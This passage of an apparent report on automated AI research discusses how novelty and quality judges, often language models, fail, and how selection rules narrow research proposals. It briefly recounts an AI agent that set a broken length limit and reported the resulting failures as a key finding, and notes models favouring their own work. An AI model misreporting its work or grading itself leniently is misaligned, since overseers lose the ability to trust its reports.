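An "other" category makes some of these gaps visible. It should have room for several proposals, because they may have nothing in common and shouldn't compete for one place. The project can also label a set of human proposals from outside it. If many of them fall into "other", or if very different ones share a cell, the axes need revising. These checks can't reveal a direction that neither the people nor the model has thought of.

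Changing the axes means relabelling every proposal in the archive. Dai and colleagues re-evaluate their archived models when they add new test tasks, so that the descriptors remain comparable. A research archive should keep its discarded proposals so that they can be relabelled too, since one that lost under the old axes may be the best in a new cell.

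## Judging novelty when the judge is the model that wrote the ideas

An archive that rewards new directions needs a judge that can tell which ones are new. That judge is often a language model. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, note that many automated research systems ask a reviewer agent to rely on its own knowledge or simply to rank the generated ideas against one another. If the reviewer and the author are the same model, the process is circular:

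1. An agent proposes a direction that the shared prior makes likely.
2. The same model compares the proposal with what it remembers of the field and decides whether it is new and interesting.
3. The archive stores what passes, and later proposals start from those entries.

A model may propose a method it learned in training under a new name because it can't recall the original paper. When asked whether the idea is new, it again fails to recall the paper and judges the idea novel. The opposite error is also likely. The model may give a low score to a proposal outside its usual range because it judges the proposal implausible or uninteresting. Both errors fill the archive with what the model already tends to produce, and a vote among ten copies of the model would mostly repeat these errors.

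### Four meanings of "new"

*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) defines novelty as the degree to which an idea departs from existing knowledge or established patterns. Under this definition, an idea's novelty depends heavily on whose knowledge it is compared with.

| New to | An example that passes | Why the same example fails another test |
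|---|---|---|
| The archive | A lie classifier, when the archive holds only debate projects | Researchers have already published lie classifiers |
| The model | A training method published after the model's training data ends | The method is already in the literature |
| The literature | A well-known test, repeated on a model released last week | Any expert would have thought of it |
| Experts | An old method with new names for all its parts | The original paper is in the literature, though the experts didn't recognise it |

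*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the research group Epoch AI asked frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains. This is a sensible test of inventiveness, but an organisation would not want its agents to spend their time rediscovering a published method.

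Proposals that are new to the archive are enough to relieve crowding, but widening the range of research requires ideas that are new to the literature, preferably ones experts wouldn't have thought of. A judge that compares proposals only with the archive can't show that the range has widened.

### Distance from earlier texts

Embedding distance replaces the model's judgment in the second step with a formula that compares the proposal with stored texts, so an idea can't pass merely because the model fails to recall its source. If the stored texts are the archive, the distance measures novelty relative to the archive only. Comparing the proposal with published papers too extends the test to the literature.

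Liu and Zhai tested ten novelty systems without anyone having to decide how novel a paper was. They sampled 100 papers from each of ten AI research tasks and scored each paper against earlier work on the same task. Then they changed the earlier work, for example by adding a copy of the paper, which should lower its novelty score. A metric based on the distance to the nearest paper passed this test every time with an exact copy and 99% of the time with a paraphrase. But when they scattered a quarter of a paper's claims among several other papers, its score fell in only 66% of cases.

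Real disputes about novelty were harder still. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had named an earlier paper that undermined a submission's novelty. Adding the named paper lowered the score in only 25% of cases, because it was usually not the submission's nearest neighbour, and its median rank was eighth. It was among the nearest 20 or so in more than half of the cases, so the k in the novelty score shouldn't be too small.

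### Searching the literature

The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete research papers, checks its ideas with a literature search. The model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, reads the results and decides whether the idea is new. The search adds evidence from outside the model's memory, but the model still chooses the queries and judges the results. If it has invented new terms for an old method, it may search for those terms and miss the earlier work.

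Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for disguised copying in 50 research documents written by language models. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, and the other 40 came from the idea-generation system in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which has a similar literature check. Thirteen experts searched for the sources of the ideas and concluded that 18 documents (36%) had taken all or much of their method from a few existing papers without credit. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all the documents), and Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for the rest.

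One of the copied proposals was called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its "resonance graph" was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of an earlier paper, and the other parts of its method matched that paper too. The proposal had passed the literature check, and the expert reviewers in the original study, who were rating novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source, hadn't noticed the copying either.

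Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume copying, which may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the experts' similarity rating by at least two points out of five. The study shows that a close copy can pass a literature check, but it can't show that models borrow more than people do, because no human proposals went through the same search.

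Gupta and Pruthi tested where such checks fail by having GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it was given the original alongside each one, 51.3% when it had to search for the original, and only 1.3% from memory alone. The main weakness was therefore in finding the original. Newer models may search better.

Liu and Zhai's results also suggest that the design of the check matters. The AI Scientist's judge, which they ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, responded correctly to 70% of exact copies and 73% of paraphrases, which is worse than simple embedding distance. Another system, RAG-Novelty, produced ratings that agreed with reviewers' scores about as well after Liu and Zhai replaced its search results with those for a random other paper, so it was apparently rating only the title and abstract.

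OpenNovelty, which must cite earlier work as evidence for its verdicts, did much better. In a smaller test on 100 papers, it identified every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases. It also caught 76% to 78% of cases where the claims were spread over several papers, and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered controls. A literature judge should therefore have to name the paper that anticipates each part of a proposal, or report that it found none.

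It may be better not to show the search results to the agent that writes the proposals. Shahhosseini and colleagues warn that relying heavily on retrieved papers can pull ideas towards topics the literature already covers well.

### A model's sense of what is interesting

Some new proposals are trivial, such as rerunning an experiment with 1,001 examples instead of 1,000. OMNI, a 2023 method by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to filter out such variations. It tells the model which tasks a learning agent already does well and asks which others would be interesting to learn next. The reasoning is that a model trained on human writing has learned some of what people find interesting.

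OMNI avoids circular judgment when the judge and the learner are different systems. In its original setting, a language model chose the tasks and a separately trained agent learned to do them. When one language model both writes research proposals and selects the interesting ones, it judges them by the same prior that produced them. Such a judge is still useful for removing trivial variants, but its approval is weak evidence that a direction is unusual.

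Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues argue in *AutoDiscovery* that human scientists disagree strongly about what is interesting, so automatically imitating their taste is unreliable. The paper instead proposes measuring how much an experiment changes the model's beliefs.

### Surprise after an experiment

AutoDiscovery gives a model a dataset and lets it choose its own hypotheses. Before testing a hypothesis, the system asks the model n times whether it is true and counts k₀ "true" answers. The model then writes and runs an analysis. The system shows it the results, asks n more times and counts k₁ "true" answers. The model's average belief in the hypothesis before and after the experiment is

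$$b_0 = \frac{1 + k_0}{2 + n}, \qquad b_1 = \frac{1 + k_0 + k_1}{2 + 2n}$$

The result counts as a surprise if the two values lie on opposite sides of 0.5. With ten answers each time, a change from 4 "true" answers to 7 moves the belief from 0.42 to 0.55, which is a surprise. A near-complete reversal from 0 to 9 doesn't count, because the second value still includes the first ten answers, so the belief only moves from 0.08 to 0.45. An organisation more interested in such reversals should rank results by the size of the change.

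This method uses data to correct the model's expectations, which avoids the circularity of a model judging its own ideas. On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, the method found 5% to 29% more surprising discoveries than other search methods. In a study with human experts, 67% of its surprising discoveries also surprised the experts.

The other third were new to the model but not to the experts. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as expanding the model's own knowledge. The surprising hypothesis in their illustration is that hurricanes with more feminine names cause different amounts of property damage, and the illustration cites a 2020 journal article for it.

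The same model also chooses the hypothesis, writes the analysis and interprets the result, so a surprising result can come from a faulty experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone should rerun a surprising result independently before the archive rewards it.

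### When experts and models disagree

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) provide the most direct evidence on model judges in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They identified the earlier work that had inspired each of a set of recent computer-science papers, gave it to six models, and asked each model for five research questions. For comparison, they reconstructed the research question behind each paper. For 50 of the papers, two experts and two model judges compared GPT-5.5's questions with the paper's own question for non-obviousness.

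| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5 | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The comparison used GPT-5.5's best question out of five, which makes the models' preference less striking. A judge that ranked all six questions at random would put one of GPT-5.5's first 83% of the time. The experts' preference for the authors' question is more informative. That question also had advantages, since it came from a well-cited paper and Sinhahajari and colleagues reconstructed it from the finished work. But human prose style doesn't explain the experts' preference, because a model had worded the authors' questions too.

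Using another company's model as the judge would not have solved this problem. On average, both judges rated GPT-5.5's questions above those written by their own model. Models from different developers may rate the same kind of question highly.

The experts complained that many of the generated questions were small variations on a background paper. Embedding distance didn't detect this, since the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the models' were. A more specific prompt worked better. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, and the models' averaged between 1.00 and 1.55. Asking about a particular weakness may therefore be more useful than asking for a general novelty score.

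Models can also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse.

Models may also give novelty too little weight. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that model-written reviews put too much emphasis on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

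### What becomes of ideas that look novel

Another way to test a judge is to compare ideas with later research. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. The model could search papers published before June 2023 for half of the ideas and received only the topic for the rest. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea's score depended on the citations and venue of its most successful close match, and an idea without a match scored zero.

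A different model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas' novelty. Among the 100 ideas written with a literature search, those it rated more novel tended to have lower later-impact scores (a correlation of −0.29). Among the other 100 ideas, the correlation was −0.14 and not statistically significant. Jiang found that many ideas with high ratings but no match were grand and vague, such as a game-theoretic framework for alignment among multiple agents, which the judge gave 8 out of 10 overall.

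This is weaker evidence against the judge than it first appears. The score rewards resemblance to published work, so an idea that nobody else pursued gets no credit, however good it is. Even a perfect judge's novelty ratings might correlate negatively with such a score. The result mainly shows that a high novelty rating doesn't predict what researchers will work on next.

Llama 3.3's training data also overlaps by six months with the period it was supposed to anticipate, since the data runs to December 2023. One of the successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method from August 2023. The idea was new relative to the papers the model could search, but IP-Adapter may have been in its training data.

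Carrying out the ideas is a more direct test. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or one from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers, which expert reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas had come from. Other experts had already scored the written ideas in the earlier study.

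| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The AI ideas lost their lead in novelty, while the human ideas' novelty score barely changed. Once reviewers could read about the experiments, they noticed missing comparisons and other weaknesses that they couldn't see in the proposals. After execution, the differences between human and AI ideas were not statistically significant when each project counted once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. It also covered only new ways of prompting language models.

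All the raters in this study were human, so replacing a model judge with experts wouldn't fully solve the problem. An archive should record separate novelty scores for the proposal and the finished project. If the finished project scores much lower, it shouldn't keep its place because of the proposal's score.

### Checking a novelty judge

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, surveyed developments up to June 2026 and concluded that even frontier models still fail to judge novelty reliably. An organisation should therefore measure its own judge's errors before letting it control an archive. It can do so with ideas whose status it already knows:

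1. Collect 50 ideas published before the judge's training cutoff, including some from obscure papers, and 50 published after it.
2. Have a person or a different model rewrite all 100 in the agents' usual format, with new names for the methods. A few of the old ideas should combine parts of two or three papers, since real copies often do.
3. Ask an expert to confirm that the rewritten ideas still describe the original methods and that the recent ones were new when they appeared.
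4. Shuffle the ideas and give each to the judge in a separate session. Limit any literature search to papers from before the training cutoff, so that the judge can find the sources of the old ideas but not the recent papers themselves.
5. Count the old ideas that the judge calls new, which are misses, and the recent ideas that it calls old, which are false alarms.

Both counts are necessary, because a judge that approves everything has no false alarms. If m is the miss rate, f is the false-alarm rate and q is the share of the agents' proposals that are really old, then the share of old ideas among those that pass is

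$$\frac{qm}{qm + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

If a quarter of the proposals are disguised copies, and the judge misses 40% of these and rejects 20% of the new ideas, about 14% of the proposals that enter the archive will be copies. This estimate is rough, since a miss rate of 40% measured on 50 ideas could reflect a true rate of about 28% to 54%.

Letting agents reword and resubmit rejected proposals makes the problem worse. If the judge's errors are independent, a copied idea with a 40% chance of passing each time has a 78% chance of passing within three attempts. The judge should therefore compare each resubmission with the rejected version and approve it only if the method has changed.

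The misses can also show what to fix. If the judge identifies a copy once it has the source paper, the search needs improvement, but if it still rates the idea as new, the comparison does. Liu and Zhai's swap is another useful test. It gives the judge search results for an unrelated paper, which should change its verdicts on the old ideas. If the verdicts don't change, the judge is probably not using the search results.

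The recent ideas in this check have all been published, so human researchers and reviewers found them acceptable. A judge could approve every one and still reject stranger proposals. Adding unpublished ideas that experts consider promising but unusual would partly address this. The organisation should also repeat the check with newer papers whenever it changes the model, because the new model may have been trained on the old test set.

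## Selecting for quality without making the surviving proposals alike

Agents can write far more proposals than an organisation can run, so a judge usually scores each one for quality and the highest scorers go ahead. If the judge gives familiar ideas higher scores, this step can remove most of the variety that a diversity objective produced.

### One threshold for every proposal

Suppose the agents write 50 familiar proposals and 50 unfamiliar ones. The familiar ones average about 6 out of 10 and the unfamiliar ones about 5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The organisation keeps everything above 7.

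A familiar proposal passes if it scores one standard deviation above its group's average, which happens 15.9% of the time. An unfamiliar one has to score two standard deviations above, which happens 2.3% of the time. On average, 7.9 familiar and 1.1 unfamiliar proposals survive, so the familiar share is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.159}{50 \times 0.159 + 50 \times 0.023} \approx 0.87$$

If the two kinds count as two directions, the effective number of directions falls from 2 to 1.3. A stricter threshold of 8 would make the imbalance worse, with about 94% of the survivors being familiar.

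Repeated selection also increases the bias toward familiar proposals. After one round, the odds are 7 to 1 in their favour. If the survivors become the parents of the next round, and the new proposals are the same kind as their parents and score as before, the odds after the second round are 49 to 1.

Keeping the best five proposals of each kind restores the balance. These ten would average about 7.2, compared with about 7.4 for the ten highest scorers regardless of kind. The average drops only slightly because the organisation replaces just three or four familiar proposals, which score about 7.1, with unfamiliar ones that score about 6.5.

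### What scientists choose to pursue

Human judges have similar preferences. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences and invited their authors to rate hypotheses about their own research questions. Twenty-six language models had written the hypotheses from a summary of each paper's question and background. Each author received five and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

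The scientists rated hypotheses that resembled the ones in their own papers as less novel but more feasible and more probable. They were also more willing to pursue these hypotheses, even after the analysis accounted for those ratings. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis rose about two and a half times as much with an extra point for probability as with an extra point for novelty.

This may be reasonable, since scientists' equipment and skills suit some projects better than others. They also knew that a model had written the hypotheses, which may have made them more cautious. But if they choose this way from a varied set of suggestions, their research will be less varied than the suggestions.

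Bao and colleagues use this to explain why their results appear to conflict with other studies. They found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, ranged more widely than those from non-reasoning models and about as widely as the human authors' own. Other studies have found that research narrows as scientists adopt AI. The narrowing could come from which suggestions scientists accept, although the survey can't show that it does.

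The result for reasoning models is encouraging, but it doesn't show how similar the proposals from many copies of one model would be. The team compared different models on the same paper, and each model's hypotheses across many papers, but didn't run one model repeatedly on one question. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, reasoning made most models' answers more conventional.

Null hypotheses, which in this study predict that an expected effect is absent, were scarce even before selection. The human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null, none of the models did. Better selection can't recover a kind of proposal that agents hardly ever write, but an archive with a cell for predictions of no effect would at least reveal the gap.

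### How well models judge quality

Bao and colleagues also had three models rate the hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. When scores are this close, a fixed threshold may pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, and small preferences can decide which proposals survive.

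Models are also poor at judging AI safety proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the team kept only the judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points.

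*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports better results. Two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems. The three best model judges' scores correlated with the experts' average score at 0.51 to 0.59, while the two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. This comparison slightly favors the models, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. Against a single expert, the models' correlations would be roughly 0.45 to 0.52. The task may also have been easier, since proposals from nine systems probably differ more in quality than five hypotheses about one paper.

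A model judge can therefore probably remove the worst proposals from a mixed set. It is much less reliable at choosing among proposals of similar quality, where a preference for familiar ideas does the most harm.

### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge, a 14-billion-parameter reward model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. For biology, the best version was right on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For comparison, independent reviewers at academic conferences agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better.

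This judge might narrow selection further, depending partly on how an organisation combines the scores. Scientists rated hypotheses like their own as more probable and feasible, so ranking by those two scores would probably favour familiar ideas, while ranking by novelty would favour less familiar ones.

Even with balanced weights, replacing many judges with one is risky. Scientists each prefer their own kind of work, so thousands of them choosing separately can still cover a wide range. A reward model trained on all their ratings mainly captures the tastes they share and applies those to every proposal. It was also trained only on hypotheses that language models wrote, so its scores are less trustworthy for ideas that models rarely propose. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that it encodes current taste and will need updating. They didn't test its effect on diversity, but using it as the only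 ranking for a whole population would probably narrow the range of proposals that survive.

Published research can provide a training signal without any ratings. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, scored proposals by their similarity to the closest paper published after a cutoff date. Fine-tuning on papers from 2024 raised one model's average score against papers from 2025 from 63.0 to 69.7. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs, experts preferred the model's proposals as often as they preferred ones derived from published papers, so the score seems to capture some quality. But like Jiang's measure of later impact, it rewards resemblance to published work, so agents trained this way learn to follow directions the field is already about to take.

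### Judges from different companies

A panel of judges seems like an obvious way to dilute one model's preferences. It helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so there is a limit to what adding more judges of the same sort can achieve.

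Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across the three datasets. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two.

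More capable judges can make even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that among more than 350 models, the more accurate ones tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

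Scientific questions show the same pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,125 questions that experts had tied to real research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The leading models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic tended to be strong and weak on the same tasks. On four of the 22 questions in a set about making porous materials, all four models made the same mistake. The researchers conclude that a majority vote among models from different companies may add little on the hardest questions.

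These questions have agreed answers, so they are only indirect evidence about taste in research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. When a model rewrote papers using the AI reviews, without adding new science, their AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points and the papers became more alike. Agents that revise their proposals to satisfy a common judge could converge in the same way, even before the judge rejects anything.

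Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market suggests that shared preferences can leave an unusual candidate with no interviews. Up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the figure doesn't measure unfairness. But if one model wrongly rejects a proposal, sending it to several others is likewise unlikely to rescue it.

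Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence to a panel of judges than mixing models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger panel was less accurate than the three leading models from different companies on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%). A mixed panel is therefore worth trying, but human judges are probably a better source of disagreement.

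### Reserving places and drawing lots

An organisation can also keep the same judge and change the selection rule. Competition within niches, as in MAP-Elites, guarantees a place to the best proposal of each kind. A quota is looser, since it reserves some places for a broad group and lets the judge fill them. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used something like a quota when generating ideas. Half of the second batch were attempts at completely new ideas, and the other half were variations on successful ones. The share of new ideas fell in later batches.

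Both rules remove the judge's preference between groups but not within them. An agent may get a reserved place by describing a familiar project in unfamiliar terms, so someone other than the agent has to assign the groups. A reserved place may also go to a poor proposal because its group has nothing better. A minimum score limits this problem, and the place can stay empty if no proposal in the group meets the minimum. In the example, about eight unfamiliar proposals would score above 6, so a minimum of 6 would usually leave enough to fill five places.

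A lottery removes the judge's influence over the final choice. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), some research funders draw at random among the applications that pass an initial quality threshold, partly because peer review is subjective, takes time and can favour particular groups.

However, a lottery can't bring back proposals that the threshold has removed. In the example, a draw among proposals scoring above 7 would still pick familiar ones 87% of the time. Lowering the threshold helps, but it has a bigger downside than reserving places.

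| Rule for choosing ten proposals | Familiar proposals among the ten | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Best five of each kind | 5 | 7.2 |
| Lottery among those above 6 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Lottery among those above 5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The lottery sacrifices less quality than the table suggests if the scores are unreliable. Suppose that scores and true quality have the same spread but a correlation of only 0.35. A point of score then predicts about a third of a point of quality, so a drop in score from 7.4 to 6.1 would mean losing less than half a point of true quality. A lottery also doesn't require labelling proposals as familiar or unfamiliar. It makes most sense when a judge can identify bad proposals but can't rank the rest, which fits much of the evidence on model judges.

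### Funding disagreement

Averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A proposal with scores of 6, 6 and 6 has the same average as one with 9, 6 and 3, but the second has a supporter who may have seen something the others missed. An organisation could reserve some places for proposals whose scores vary widely, or let each judge choose one proposal regardless of the others' opinions.

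This rule will also let through more bad proposals. If each of five judges gives a bad proposal a top score 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the proposal has a 23% chance of receiving at least one top score. Asking the judge who gave the top score for a specific reason, which another judge can check, would catch some of these errors.

Disagreement between a model and an experienced researcher is more informative than disagreement between copies of one model. The copies' scores differ mostly because of random variation in their answers, so funding proposals on that basis is an expensive way to choose at random. A proposal that the researcher rates highly and every model rates poorly is a good candidate for a reserved place, because the models' shared prior would otherwise eliminate it.

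### Cheap experiments instead of opinions

The organisation can rely less on anyone's judgement when it can test a proposal with a small experiment. Si and colleagues built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. On one problem, training a small model to do mathematics, ten rounds of search found a method that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method.

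Selecting by experimental results can still make ideas alike. When Si and colleagues used the scores as rewards to train a model that proposes ideas, the average idea improved but the best one didn't. The model had converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. This can happen even when the scores are accurate, because ideas that reliably produce a small gain raise the average reward more than risky ideas that usually fail. So the organisation needs niches or quotas even when it selects by results.

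Small experiments are also biased towards ideas that work at a small scale and show results quickly. Their results depend on who writes the code, too. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when the same model implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. Unfamiliar ideas may be especially likely to fail because of how they are implemented. A failed run should count against an idea only if someone has checked that the code tested it.

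### When unfamiliar proposals are simply worse

These remedies all make sense only if some of the rejected proposals deserved a chance. But an unfamiliar idea may score low because it is bad, which may also be why nobody has pursued it.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *IdeaTaste*. They had agents write research proposals using only literature published through 2025 and compared the proposals with papers from 2026. Eleven reviewers rated 192 of these documents without knowing which ones the agents had written. The table gives the average ratings for expected success on a scale from 0 to 100.

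| Document | With a counterpart on the other side | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' proposals | 54 | 47 |
| Human papers | 69 | 72 |

Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Organisations should therefore be wary of rewarding strangeness for its own sake. But the evidence isn't decisive, because each group contained only 48 documents and the two groups of proposals had almost the same overall ratings (39 and 38). Reviewers also correctly guessed that a proposal came from an AI in 86% of their reviews. Expected success is an opinion, and may reflect the same preference for familiar ideas that Bao and colleagues found.

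The human papers that no agent's proposal matched did at least as well as the other human papers, so an idea that the models miss may still be good. An idea that a model proposed but no human pursued deserves more suspicion.

If one group really is worse, noise in the scores is a further reason to be suspicious of its high-scoring proposals. Suppose the one-point gap in the example is real and half of the variation in scores within each group is noise. The best estimate of a proposal's true quality is then halfway between its score and its group's average. A familiar proposal that scores 7 is probably worth 6.5, while an unfamiliar one with the same score is probably worth 6.

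However, an organisation often cares more about its best result than its average one. Suppose the true quality of unfamiliar proposals has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while that of familiar proposals has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of the unfamiliar proposals would then have a quality above 9, compared with only 0.13% of the familiar ones. Selecting a few unfamiliar proposals could therefore be useful even though most would fail, provided that experiments requiring few resources can identify the good ones.

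The organisation can check its judge by running experiments on both familiar and unfamiliar proposals across a range of scores, including some that the judge rejected. If unfamiliar proposals that score 6 succeed as often as familiar ones that score 7, the judge is penalising unfamiliarity by about a point, and the organisation can add the point back. If familiar and unfamiliar proposals with equal scores succeed equally often, the unfamiliar ones deserve their low scores. Reliably telling a 20% success rate from a 30% one takes almost 300 experiments of each kind, so this check is practical only where experiments need few resources. Elsewhere, a small quota for unfamiliar proposals limits the losses if the judge is right and slowly gathers evidence on whether it is wrong.

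## How Google's AI co-scientist spreads its hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist enters all its hypotheses in one tournament and develops the winners. Ranking all hypotheses together tends to remove unfamiliar ideas, but some parts of the system counteract this. Google introduced the system in February 2025 as a group of cooperating agents built on its Gemini 2.0 model. Nature accepted the peer-reviewed account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* by Gottweis, Costa and colleagues (2026), in May 2026.

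A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor agent turns the goal into a plan and assigns tasks to six kinds of specialised agent. These agents all run the same model with different instructions, so the shared prior influences the hypotheses, the reviews and the ranking.

### From a research goal to a pool of hypotheses

One of the system's first real goals came from microbiologists at Imperial College London who study pieces of parasitic DNA inside bacteria. Some of these pieces build their own protein shell but need a tail from a virus to inject themselves into a new cell. The microbiologists had found identical pieces in very different species of bacteria and asked how this could happen, since a virus normally infects only a few related species.

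The generation agent writes the first hypotheses by searching the literature, building chains of assumptions and simulating debates between experts. The search brings in material that the model might not recall, but Shahhosseini and colleagues warn that it can also pull hypotheses towards well-covered topics. A simulated debate also narrows the range somewhat, since it ends with one refined hypothesis. Later in the run, the agent spreads the pool most directly by looking for areas that the existing hypotheses don't cover.

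The system's final suggestions for the Imperial goal covered five directions. The first was that the shells can attach to tails from many different viruses. Others concerned how the DNA enters a cell, how it inserts itself into the chromosome, and whether it can travel without a virus, for example by direct transfer between bacteria.

The reflection agent first reviews each hypothesis quickly and discards those that look wrong or unoriginal. It then reviews the rest more fully, checking them against the literature. In a deeper check, it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and tests each one separately. If an assumption is false, the agent considers whether the hypothesis depends on it. This gives an unfamiliar idea a better chance than a single overall score would, because one repairable mistake doesn't necessarily rule it out.

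### One match in the tournament

The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K limits how far one match can move a rating.

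New hypotheses start with a rating of 1200. Suppose a new hypothesis about direct transfer between bacteria is compared with the virus-tail hypothesis, which has reached 1400. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win would raise its rating by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1224 and lower the virus-tail hypothesis to 1376. A loss would lower the new hypothesis's rating by only about 8 points.

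The model also judges the matches. It compares leading hypotheses through a simulated debate over several turns and lower-ranked ones in a single comparison. Any preference it has for familiar ideas affects the ratings. If it picks the familiar hypothesis in 64% of matches between equally good ones, their ratings will tend to settle about 100 points apart, the gap at which Elo predicts a 64% win rate. Running more matches would make the estimate of this gap more certain but wouldn't correct the bias.

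The system partly offsets this by being more likely to match similar hypotheses with each other, which resembles the local competition that Lehman and Stanley used for their simulated creatures. A match only moves points from one hypothesis to another, so a group of hypotheses that played only each other would keep an average of 1200 regardless of their quality. The best hypothesis about direct transfer could then rate as highly as the best one about virus tails, even if the judge would prefer every tail hypothesis to it.

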